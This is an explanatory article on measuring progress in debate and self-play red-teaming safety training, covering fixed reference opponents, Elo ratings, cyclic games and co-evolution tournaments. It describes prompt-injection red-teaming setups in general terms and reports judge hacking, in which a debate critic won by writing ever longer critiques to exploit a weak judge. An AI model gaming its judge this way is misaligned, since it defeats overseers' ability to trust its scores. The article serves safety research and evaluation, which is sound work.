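# Fixed reference opponents for evaluating debate and self-play safety training

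## What is a fixed reference opponent, and why would safety training need one?

A fixed reference opponent is an opponent whose behaviour stays the same while the models tested against it change. Developers of game-playing AI use such opponents to check whether a player is getting stronger. They matter for AI safety because some methods for making language models honest, or hard to misuse, rely on self-play, in which a model trains against itself, an earlier copy of itself, or another model trained at the same time. When both players keep learning, the score between them reflects only their relative strength, so it can stay flat even if both improve a great deal, or rise when neither has improved.

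Two families of safety training, debate and self-play red-teaming, work this way. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the kinds of output that earned higher rewards.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of passports, because each debater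 has a reason to bring up whatever would undermine the other's case.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. The debates are for training, and once training is over the model can answer without an opponent.

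In a current version from Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a single language model plays both roles. As generator it solves a mathematics problem, and as critic it reads the solution and argues that the answer is wrong. A smaller model, which isn't trained during the run, judges each exchange by voting eight times. The generator's reward, r, is the share of votes it wins, and the critic's is 1 − r, so if the generator wins six votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The rewards add up to one rather than zero, but this doesn't change how either side should play. The researchers chose a weak judge to imitate a future in which people or older models must supervise a more capable model.

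### Self-play red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. In self-play red-teaming, an attacker model writes hostile inputs, a defender model tries to withstand them, and both learn from the results.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-RedTeam. Each round starts from a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites a harmful seed to look more innocent and a harmless one to look more suspicious. The defender replies, and automatic classifiers then label whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns reward for a harmless reply, and for refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones. The attacker's reward from the contest is the reverse.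 Without the harmless seeds, the defender could learn to refuse everything.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version that OpenAI runs. It mainly targets prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working. The attacker scores if the agent obeys the hidden instructions, and the defender scores if it ignores them and finishes its original task. In its announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI explains that the defender must finish the task because a model that does less is harder to attack, but this gives a developer no useful robustness.

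The usual measure in debate is the win rate, the share of matches a player wins. In red-teaming it is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker makes the defender break its rules. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, which depends on the harmful goals in the test, what the attacker may do, and how the testers define and detect success. The rate also depends on the counting rule. One GPT-Red experiment counts a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds, while OpenAI's announcement averages over all attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the averaging rule gives 5%, and the at-least-one rule gives 64% after twenty attempts.

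### One flat curve, two histories

Suppose a laboratory trains an attacker and a defender against each other for a month, and the attack success rate is 50% on both the first day and the last. The laboratory has kept checkpoints (copies of a model saved at particular points in training), so it can match the old attacker against the new defender and the new attacker against the old defender. Here are two sets of results it might get.

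| | Against old defender | Against new defender |
|---|---|---|
| Case one, old attacker | 50% | 20% |
| Case one, new attacker | 80% | 50% |
| Case two, old attacker | 50% | 50% |
| Case two, new attacker | 50% | 50% |

In case one, both sides improved a lot. The new attacker breaks the old defender four times in five, and the new defender holds the old attacker to one success in five. In case two, a month of computing produced no improvement that shows up in these matches. The training curve is the same in both cases because, during training, each attacker faced only the defender from the same stage. The cases differ only in the cross-matches, where one side is a frozen copy.

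More training data would not help, as a little algebra shows. Suppose the log-odds of a successful attack equal the attacker's strength, a, minus the defender's strength, d. (Elo ratings in chess rest on a similar assumption.) Even odds mean that a = d. Now let both sides improve by the same amount, k. The new difference is (a + k) − (d + k) = a − d, so no number of matches between the current players can reveal k. Matches against a frozen opponent can. In case one, k is about 1.39, the log-odds of 80%, and the log-odds of 20% are about −1.39. Real models need not follow this formula, and they can even beat one another in a circle, but matches between current players can still hide improvement that both sides share.

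When an attacker and a defender train against each other, a developer cannot tell from a flat score whether both are improving at the same rate or neither is improving. The first case is called the Red Queen effect. The biologist Leigh Van Valen named it in 1973 after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". A changing score is not much easier to interpret. If attack success falls from 50% to 20%, the defender may have got better or the attacker may have got worse. Simione and Nolfi (2019) make both points about simulated predator and prey robots that evolve against each other, in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*.

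A flat line could also mean that the game has reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. This third reading is tempting in safety training because Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if their game reaches such an equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt, as judged by their reward model. They also acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. A developer can't tell from a flat line alone whether the two models have reached equilibrium, are still improving against each other, or have stopped learning.

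Researchers encountered this ambiguity well before anyone applied self-play to language models. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. The agents went through as many as six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy. For example, hiders built forts and seekers used ramps to climb in. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered their last defence. Baker and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from reward alone whether the agents were improving evenly or had stagnated, and they wrote five separate fixed tests of skills such as counting objects and building a shelter.

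Both of the invented cases have real counterparts in language models. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. Against its own copy from 16 training steps earlier, the learning model's win rate barely changed, at 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that did not change, the untrained base model won 18.7% on average across six games, and the model trained on all three games won 59.5%. That gain may overstate how much better the model became at strategy. About two fifths of it comes from a single dice game that the base model almost never won, and the base model did worse at tic-tac-toe than a player choosing moves at random, so part of the improvement may be that the model learned to play legal moves. The model still improved, and the self-play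 win rates don't show it.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) found the other outcome in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. In the strictly competitive version of their negotiation game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the average self-play score is always zero. The researchers therefore tested the models in 100 games against GPT-4 after each round of training. The models had become better at reaching valid agreements with themselves but had not improved against GPT-4.

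### Where the opponents come from

Freezing a language model opponent means fixing more than its weights. Changing its instructions, its tools, the randomness of its output or the number of attempts it gets will change how it plays. Changing the judge changes the scores even if both players stay the same. A frozen opponent may still respond differently to the same input, provided the probability of each possible response stays the same.

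The easiest fixed opponents to obtain are earlier checkpoints of the model itself or of the opponent it trained with. Wallace and colleagues, for example, tested successive checkpoints of their attacker against earlier and later checkpoints of the defender. A developer can use such matches to check whether training is still changing anything and whether a model has lost the ability to handle an attack it used to handle. But checkpoints from the same training run tend to share blind spots, so a defender can beat every earlier version of its training opponent and still fall to an attack that none of them tried.

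Independently built opponents partly avoid this problem. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs try to crash each other inside a shared computer memory. In the full method, each new program evolves to beat all of its predecessors. The researchers tested the evolved programs against human-written ones that had played no part in the evolution. A program evolved against just one opponent typically beat only about 28% of the human-written programs. In red-teaming, attacks that people wrote for an earlier competition can serve as the independent opponents. A developer can use independent opponents to test whether a skill carries over to opponents the model didn't train against, and to compare models trained by quite different methods on one scale, such as a debate-trained model and one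 that learned from the judge alone.

A rising score against a fixed opponent is evidence of general improvement only if the model did not train against that opponent. In a separate run, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a model against a frozen Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. They concluded that the model had learned to exploit a static opponent, because its gains on other tasks were smaller than those from self-play.

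The remaining source makes use of this weakness. The developer freezes the model under test and trains a new opponent solely to beat it. The result is evidence of how badly the model could do against someone who has studied it, which is close to what a safety team worries about, since real attackers adapt. It is a lower bound on the model's weakness (its exploitability, in game theory), because a stronger or luckier search might have found more. Each model gets its own opponent, so the developer must hold the training recipe and budget constant from one test to the next. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

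Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to adopt a new red-teaming method. The defender trained with this method now stops most attacks from old checkpoints of the attacker it trained against. But it does no better than a defender without this training against attacks written by outsiders, and a freshly trained attacker breaks it within a day. Together, these results show that the method taught the defender to handle its training attacker and very little else. Any one of them alone could have supported a more favorable or less favorable conclusion.

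### Scores against known answers

This matters less when developers can check a model's answers against an answer key, as they can for some tasks. Kenton and colleagues picked mathematics because a program can compare the final answer with a reference answer. They kept the reference answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure accuracy. They point out that a laboratory with such labels for a task could train on them directly and wouldn't need a judge. They want to use debate for tasks such as summarising long documents or the records of a coding agent's work, open-ended research, and weighing competing values, none of which has an answer key. Without one, a developer cannot tell which checkpoint was the most accurate or when to stop training.

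Opponent-based scores are available for those tasks, but in debate they measure how well a debater convinces a judge. A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right, which is called judge hacking. In DeepMind's preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem. Freezing the critic's opponent would not have fixed this, because the same judge would have scored those matches too.

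In red-teaming, a program can sometimes check exactly whether a single attack worked. For example, if the developer has told the defender never to reveal a PIN, the program can search the reply for it. But the attack success rate still depends on the attacker, and nobody has a complete list of the attacks a defender should withstand.

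## Why do win rates and Elo ratings from self-play mislead?

A laboratory that saves one checkpoint a day for a month ends up with 30 models and 435 possible pairings. Developers usually condense the win rates from these pairings into one number per model, most commonly an Elo rating. Arpad Elo devised the rating for chess players, and developers now also use it for Go programs, video-game agents and language models. A model's rating depends on which players are in the pool and who plays whom, and ratings can predict the wrong winner when players beat one another in a circle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

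### The formula

Each player has a rating, R. The predicted chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ra − Rb)/400))

If A leads by 200 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%. The formula rests on the same assumption as the attacker-and-defender algebra in the previous section, but uses Elo points instead of log-odds. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points, so the hidden improvement of 1.39 in that example would be about 241 points.

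After each match between A and B, A's rating changes by K(S − E), and B's changes by the same amount in the other direction. S is A's score (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the chance of winning that the formula gave A beforehand, and K scales the change. With K at 32, a player rated 200 points above its opponent gains about 8 points for winning and drops about 24 for losing. The ratings settle once each player's total score equals the total that the formula predicts for it.

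The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, Ra − Rb. Adding 500 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so a rating of 1,800 can be interpreted only relative to the other players in the pool. Chess has several rating scales. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) needed players with ratings on more than one system to convert ratings from the website Lichess into those of the US and international chess federations.

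A tester can fix the zero point of the Elo scale with an anchor, a frozen opponent whose rating the tester sets at, say, 1,000. Two laboratories that use the same anchor then share a zero point. The anchor doesn't solve the other problems in this section, because those concern the rating gaps between players.

### A rising rating in a game with known answers

In most games nobody can say how far a strong program is from perfect play. Nim is an exception because its correct strategy was published in 1901. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the right move, a player writes each heap's size in binary and, for each digit position, counts the heaps that have a 1 there. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, at least one move makes every count even, and any such move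 wins. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the winning first move is to take the whole heap of 9.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a program on Nim in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play. The program used a policy network to suggest moves, a value network to estimate who was winning, and a search that used both to look ahead. Each new version started with a rating of 1,000 and played against all the earlier versions. The rating climbed quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six, and with seven it largely levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. The networks' training errors also fell.

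The researchers then compared the networks with the known strategy. On five heaps, the value network could tell winning positions from losing ones about 90% of the time by round 500. Its accuracy was a little over 60% on six heaps and about 50% on seven, the same as random guessing. The seven-heap policy network picked the winning move hardly more often than a random player. The opening position with seven heaps has three winning moves, and the program found none of them even after simulating more than four million lines of play.

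The rating rose because later versions did beat earlier ones. Zhou and Riis think the seven-heap networks had memorized positions that came up often in self-play. A version can beat its predecessors this way while learning almost nothing about the game's underlying rule. Even the successful five-heap program misjudged some positions badly. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, its policy network put 97.4% of its weight on a losing move, and four million simulations didn't correct the mistake.

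Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion and an expert. A champion gets the best possible result from the standard starting position, perhaps by steering every game into familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in any position that can legally arise. Elo ratings from ordinary games measure progress towards being a champion, but a developer worried about adversaries cares more about expertise, because an adversary will look for unfamiliar positions.

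This study is limited as evidence against Elo. The rating measured the whole program, including its search, while the accuracy figures measured only the networks and covered many positions that good players would seldom reach. Nim may also be close to a worst case, because changing one counter can reverse who is winning, and neural networks find that kind of rule hard to learn. The same program found the best strategy within ten rounds in a variant where each player owned certain heaps and the even-or-odd rule no longer mattered. So the study shows that a self-play rating can rise while the networks' judgment stays near chance, but not how often this happens.

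### Rock, paper, scissors

Nim has a correct way to play, and a perfect player would come out on top. But if three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, none of them is best. The relation "usually beats" is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. It isn't transitive here. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper, so the three form a cycle.

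Suppose the three play each other equally often. Each wins all its matches against one opponent and loses all of them against the other, so each has an average score of 50%. Elo fits its ratings to total scores, so it gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, even though the outcome of every match is certain. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) says Elo has "no predictive power" here. Playing more matches would only bring the three ratings closer to equal.

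If a second player who always chooses scissors joins, the two scissors players tie with each other, which counts as half a win for each.

| Player | Average score, three players | Average score, two scissors | Elo rating, two scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 67% | +92 |
| Scissors (each) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 33% | −92 |

Rock now beats two of its three opponents, so its average score rises to two thirds and paper's drops to one third, though no player's strategy has changed. Rock's Elo rating is therefore 184 points above paper's. That gap implies a 74% chance that rock beats paper, but rock always loses to paper. With nine copies of scissors, rock's average would be 90%.

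### Copies and schedules

Copies of a player distort Elo ratings even when the players form a clear order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one of each player, the best-fitting Elo ratings predict that A beats C about 78% of the time instead of 90%. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because nearly all the matches now involve a B. Those close matches largely determine the ratings, and the lopsided results between A and C have little effect.

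Self-play routinely produces near-copies. Two checkpoints saved an hour apart, for example, may play almost identically. If a laboratory saves checkpoints more often during one stage of training, that stage's style of play gets more weight in every average and every rating, and a model that happens to do well against that style will look stronger than it is. Unlike plain averages and Elo ratings, some replacement scores, such as the Nash averaging that *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes, give duplicates no extra weight.

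Elo ratings can also depend on the schedule of matches. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that unless the log-odds between players add up exactly as the Elo formula requires, at least two schedules give the same players different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules whose pairings form a chain or a branching tree, with only one path between any two players. The rating gap between two players is then the sum of the gaps along that path.

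In a softened version of rock-paper-scissors, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 75% probability. A 75% win rate corresponds to an Elo gap of 191 points. If only A–B and B–C matches take place, A ends up 191 points above B and 382 above C, and the formula predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, when the true figure is 25%. If only B–C and C–A matches take place, B is rated highest and A lowest. If all three pairs play equally often, all three players get the same rating. Hamilton and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed schedule that links all the players, exactly one set of final ratings exists. Ratings therefore settle at different values under each of these schedules, so a rating that has stopped changing isn't necessarily right.

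Self-play training tends to follow such a chain, because each model plays the version closest to it. Suppose each new checkpoint plays only its immediate predecessor, wins 75% of the games, and receives a rating 191 points higher. If the model's style cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, then after 30 checkpoints its rating has risen by about 5,700 points, but it plays exactly as it did at the start.

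Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write that self-play has a hidden assumption that a model which beats the last version has also improved against all the earlier ones. This assumption holds in transitive games but can fail in any other. Zhou and Riis reduced this risk in Nim by matching each version against all its ancestors. For the seven-heap program, that took about 200 hours of computing.

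### How common are cycles?

How much win rates and Elo ratings mislead depends on how much a real contest resembles rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and both sides have the same options, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, the result of a match is the difference between the two players' ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses cancel out when averaged over all opponents.

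Suppose that, among three players, A beats B by 2 in log-odds (88% of games), B beats C by 2 (88%), and A beats C by 1 (73%). The transitive part of these results comes from rating each player by its average log-odds against everyone, counting zero against itself. A's rating is (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1. Subtracting the differences between these ratings from the log-odds leaves the non-transitive part.

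| Match | Observed log-odds | Difference in ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B against C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A against C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In the last column, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, as in rock-paper-scissors. This small cycle is added to an overall ranking of the players by strength. A single rating per player can describe the ranking but not the cycle.

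Cycles occur among serious programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* analyzes Go results from seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and an older program called Zen. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat one with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs predicted the wrong favorite in two of these three pairings. A rating with extra numbers for cyclic effects predicted the right favorite in all three.

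In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed a general picture of where such cycles lie. The picture arranges all the ways of playing a game from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, and its width at each height shows how much cycling occurs among players of that strength. They expected games that people enjoy to have the shape of a spinning top. The shape is narrow near the top because there are few ways to play extremely well, so matches there depend mostly on skill. It is wide in the middle, where there are many styles, each good against some and bad against others. It narrows again at the bottom because there are also few ways to lose to everybody.

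"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games like Go contain very long cycles among strategies of middling skill, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, two players use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, then win or lose according to a list agreed in advance. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. The possible length of the cycle depends on how many bits each player can send before the result is settled. In Go, each can send at least 1,000, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even tic-tac-toe allows any pattern among 47 strategies. But hardly anyone trying to win would play like this, so the proof doesn't settle whether trained programs run into cycles.

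Czarnecki and colleagues sampled roughly 1,000 players from each of nine games. Most were standard search programs set to different depths and random seeds, and some tried to lose. To measure cycling, they found the mixture of players that no other player could beat on average, took its members as the top layer, removed them, and repeated. A layer with many members means that no single player dominates at that level. In all the games that people play, the middle layers had the most members and the layers at both ends had few. But in Colonel Blotto, a game theory problem about dividing troops among battlefields, the layers kept growing towards the top.

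They also simulated training on these results, requiring each new player to beat a population of opponents on average. With small populations, training got stuck in cycles. With populations above a certain size, which varied by game, it reached the best players in almost every experiment. One opponent was enough only in an artificial game built to obey the Elo formula. Similarly, an evaluation with too few opponents can miss most of the styles of play at a given skill level.

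Search programs may not play like people, so Sanjaya and colleagues tested the idea on over a billion records of human chess games from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They found the most cycling among players rated between 1300 and 1700, and less above and below that range. Most players are also rated in this range, and they suggest that people may get stuck there because so many styles can counter theirs. *JiangJun*, a 2023 paper on Xiangqi (Chinese chess), reports a similar pattern in human games from another website.

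The chess result is weaker than the figure of a billion games suggests. The researchers sampled 120,000 Lichess games a month, or about 1.4 million for each year's chart. They treated each band of ratings as one player, and averaging over the many people in a band would usually hide a cycle among three individuals. When two bands had no games against each other, the researchers used the Elo prediction instead, which is transitive by construction. These gaps are most likely at the very top and bottom, where there are few players, so the substituted predictions could account for part of the narrowing.

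Two more general results help predict when cycles should be rare. *The Network HHD* (2020) shows that a tournament is more transitive when a player's performance against one opponent is a good guide to its performance against another. This is a concern for red-teaming, because Wallace and colleagues found that attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on others. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) shows that groups of very similar players tend to be highly transitive. When players differ only slightly, the effect of those differences is close to linear, and a game in which the effect is exactly linear has no cycles.

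Checkpoints from one stretch of training play very similarly, so we would expect them to form a consistent Elo ladder even in a game full of cycles. That ladder is poor evidence of how they would fare against an outside opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues make a related point about any finite pool of players. Someone who has only seen rock play paper will conclude that paper is better, because they haven't seen scissors.

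### Orderly games that still break the formula

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) points out that Elo can go wrong even without cycles, because its formula requires the log-odds of winning to add up. If A's log-odds of beating B are 2 and B's log-odds of beating C are 2, then A's log-odds of beating C must be 4, which is a 98% win rate. The three players in the table above violate this rule even though they have a consistent order, with A first, B second and C third.

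Win rates and Elo ratings from self-play can rank the wrong player first. Suppose player 1 beats each of two other players 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best of the three, since it wins more often than it loses against both opponents. But player 2 has a higher average win rate, 70% against 55%, because it beats player 3 so often. Elo ratings from a full round of matches put player 2 about 77 points ahead, which implies a 61% chance of beating player 1, although it wins only 45% of those matches. In the same way, a defender that stops nearly every weak attack could outrank a more robust one if the pool contains enough weak attackers.

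As a remedy, Bertrand and colleagues propose the disc decomposition, which gives each player two numbers. When the game is transitive, these are the player's strength, u, and its consistency, v, and the log-odds of i beating j are v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j). A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If everyone's consistency is 1, the formula is the same as Elo's. In the example, player 1 has high strength and low consistency, so it can rank first without beating any opponent nearly every time. The two numbers can also describe a cycle, but then they no longer simply represent strength and consistency.

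The researchers hid a fifth of the results in the nine-game data and some other sets of matches, then used each method to predict them. On average, the disc decomposition predicted them better than Elo, with the largest gains in games known for cycles, such as Blotto and a simplified poker. On randomly generated results, its extra parameters only fitted the noise. They also didn't improve predictions for Connect Four, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

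They also fitted the method to 4.7 million chess games and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. When they kept only pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the fit was fully transitive. StarCraft was mostly transitive but less so than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair. The chess games came from an elite database, in which players rated above 2400 face opponents rated above 2200. Cycles should be rare near the top of the spinning top, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the cycles that Sanjaya and colleagues found in chess.

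### The case for Elo

Elo still predicts results better than these problems might suggest. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested its assumptions on eight sets of real matches, including chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' answers. The data contradicted the formula in all eight. They then used several rating methods to predict each match from the ones before it.

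The table gives the average prediction error for four of the sets. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.693. The "vector rating" gives each player several numbers so that it can represent cycles, and the "pair record" uses the past win rate between the two players.

| Matches | Players | Games per player | Elo | Vector rating | Pair record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 7,000 | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
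| StarCraft | 22,000 | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone (a card game) | 27 | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Elo predicts results better than more detailed models when each player has few games, but loses this advantage when each has thousands. Tang and colleagues attribute this to how many values each method has to learn. For 1,000 players, Elo needs 1,000 ratings, while a record for every pair needs 499,500 win rates, most of them for players who have never met. With few games, a slightly wrong model that learns quickly predicts better than a more accurate one that needs more data. They also prove that, given enough matches, Elo's average error comes close to that of the best fixed set of ratings chosen in hindsight, even when players change over time. If the contest is nearly transitive, that best set predicts results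 well, and Elo can approach its accuracy while learning only one rating per player.

Low average error is a good reason to use Elo for a website with 100,000 chess players. It is weaker evidence about the unusual pairings that matter in a safety test, because the average mostly reflects the pairings that happen often. A model can have excellent average results and still lose badly to one rare opponent. Tang and colleagues also warn that under some match schedules, Elo can fail to rank players consistently even when a consistent ranking exists.

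A laboratory also rarely faces the shortage of matches that tennis does, so it can usually measure the win rate for every pair of models directly. Twenty frozen models form 190 pairs, so playing 100 matches per pair takes 19,000 matches. That is feasible when a program or a model judges, but not when people have to read every debate. With 100 matches, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the Elo prediction for a pair misses the observed rate by 20 points, as it would for many pairs in a game with strong cycles, the laboratory should rely on the observed rate.

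## Can a model's own earlier versions serve as the reference?

Earlier checkpoints are easy to obtain as reference opponents, but a model's results against them are limited evidence of how well it would do against unrelated opponents. Researchers in competitive co-evolution have studied matches against earlier versions since the 1990s, mostly with simulated robots. They keep two populations, such as predators and prey, and score each individual by its results against the other population. High scorers reproduce with random changes to form the next generation. Because both populations keep changing, the scores have the same defect as self-play scores. The usual fix is to save the best individual of each generation (its leader) and hold matches between leaders from different generations.

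### Three checkpoints

Suppose a laboratory saves three checkpoints of a model that plays a game against itself. The table gives two possible sets of results, with each cell showing how often the row's checkpoint beats the column's.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, checkpoint 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Run A, checkpoint 2 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Run A, checkpoint 3 | 85% | 70% | 50% |
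| Run B, checkpoint 1 | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Run B, checkpoint 2 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Run B, checkpoint 3 | 30% | 70% | 50% |

In both runs, each checkpoint beats the one before it 70% of the time, so a rating based only on those matches would not distinguish the runs. Reading down a column can show whether a run is making progress, because the opponent stays the same. Against checkpoint 1, checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 score 50%, 70% and 85% in run A, and 50%, 70% and 30% in run B. The drop from 70% to 30% is forgetting, since checkpoint 3 usually loses to an opponent that checkpoint 2 usually beat.

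Run B also contains a cycle, in which checkpoint 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3. Three checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether training is repeating the same styles, but a fourth would help. If the model has returned to its original style, checkpoint 4 will score about 50% against checkpoint 1, 30% against checkpoint 2 and 70% against checkpoint 3. If it has recovered the lost skill and kept the newer ones, it will beat all three. Checkpoint 4 beats checkpoint 3 in both cases, so the laboratory has to test it against checkpoints 1 and 2 to tell which has happened.

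Thomas Miconi, who studied artificial evolution, proposed names for these differences in 2009. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. Both runs in the table show local progress, but only run A shows historical progress. Neither run's results can establish global progress, because all the opponents come from the same run. A checkpoint that beats all the others may be strong, or its opponents may be weak. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) notes that when everyone plays everyone, the results only compare the players with one another.

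Researchers have since filled in tables like these for models trained to debate and for attackers and defenders trained together.

### Who plays whom

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a widely used chart of such matches, "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponent" (CIAO), for simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run ends, the leader of each generation in one population plays the other population's leaders from the same generation and every earlier one. The researcher shades each result on a triangular grid. Smooth shading from one corner to the far edge means the latest individuals beat their oldest opponents most easily, which is evidence of historical progress. Diagonal bands mean the populations are cycling at a regular pace.

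Real plots are often harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 published examples. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten were an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling, but when Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players for rock-paper-scissors, they found that both irregular cycling and random drift can produce them. A developer with a patchy table of checkpoint results can therefore doubt that progress was steady, but needs to look at how the checkpoints play before concluding that they cycle. Cartlidge and Bullock did this in one experiment by tracking when each population's leader favored rock or paper, and saw the pattern repeat about every 40 generations.

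Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew's hall of fame, from 1997, is a training method rather than a measurement. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes how the researcher keeps the best opponent from each generation and makes new individuals face these old opponents as well as the current ones. This encourages historical progress, but the old opponents are no longer an independent test because they have been used in training.

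Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano tested the hall of fame on predator and prey robots in 1998. Robots evolved with it were better at beating their own ancestors. But *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, by Miconi and Channon, reports that in some circumstances they lost to robots evolved without it. One explanation is that old opponents make up a growing share of each robot's test, so robots specialize in beating them. The effect may not be permanent. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compares four training methods on a predator-and-prey task, including one that draws all its opponents from a hall of fame. All four eventually produced global progress, though at different rates and with different amounts of backsliding.

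Nolfi and Floreano also introduced the master tournament, in which each generation's leader plays the opposing leaders of every generation, past and future. The results form a square grid made of the two populations' CIAO triangles. The grid shows whether individuals became better against opponents that evolved after them. This is stronger evidence than beating ancestors, but it isn't available for the newest checkpoint, which is usually the one a laboratory wants to release. A full tournament also takes a lot of compute. With 500 generations it has 250,000 pairings, so Miconi and Channon used roughly every tenth leader, which reduced the number to 2,500.

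Stanley and Miikkulainen (2011), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, object that a master tournament ranks individuals by how many opponents they beat, regardless of which ones. If A beats 499 of 500 opponents and B beats 498, A ranks higher even if B beats A. They instead use a dominance tournament, which builds a list of generation leaders. The first generation's leader goes on the list automatically, and a later leader is added only if it beats every leader already on the list. The list therefore can't contain a cycle, and building it takes far fewer matches than a master tournament.

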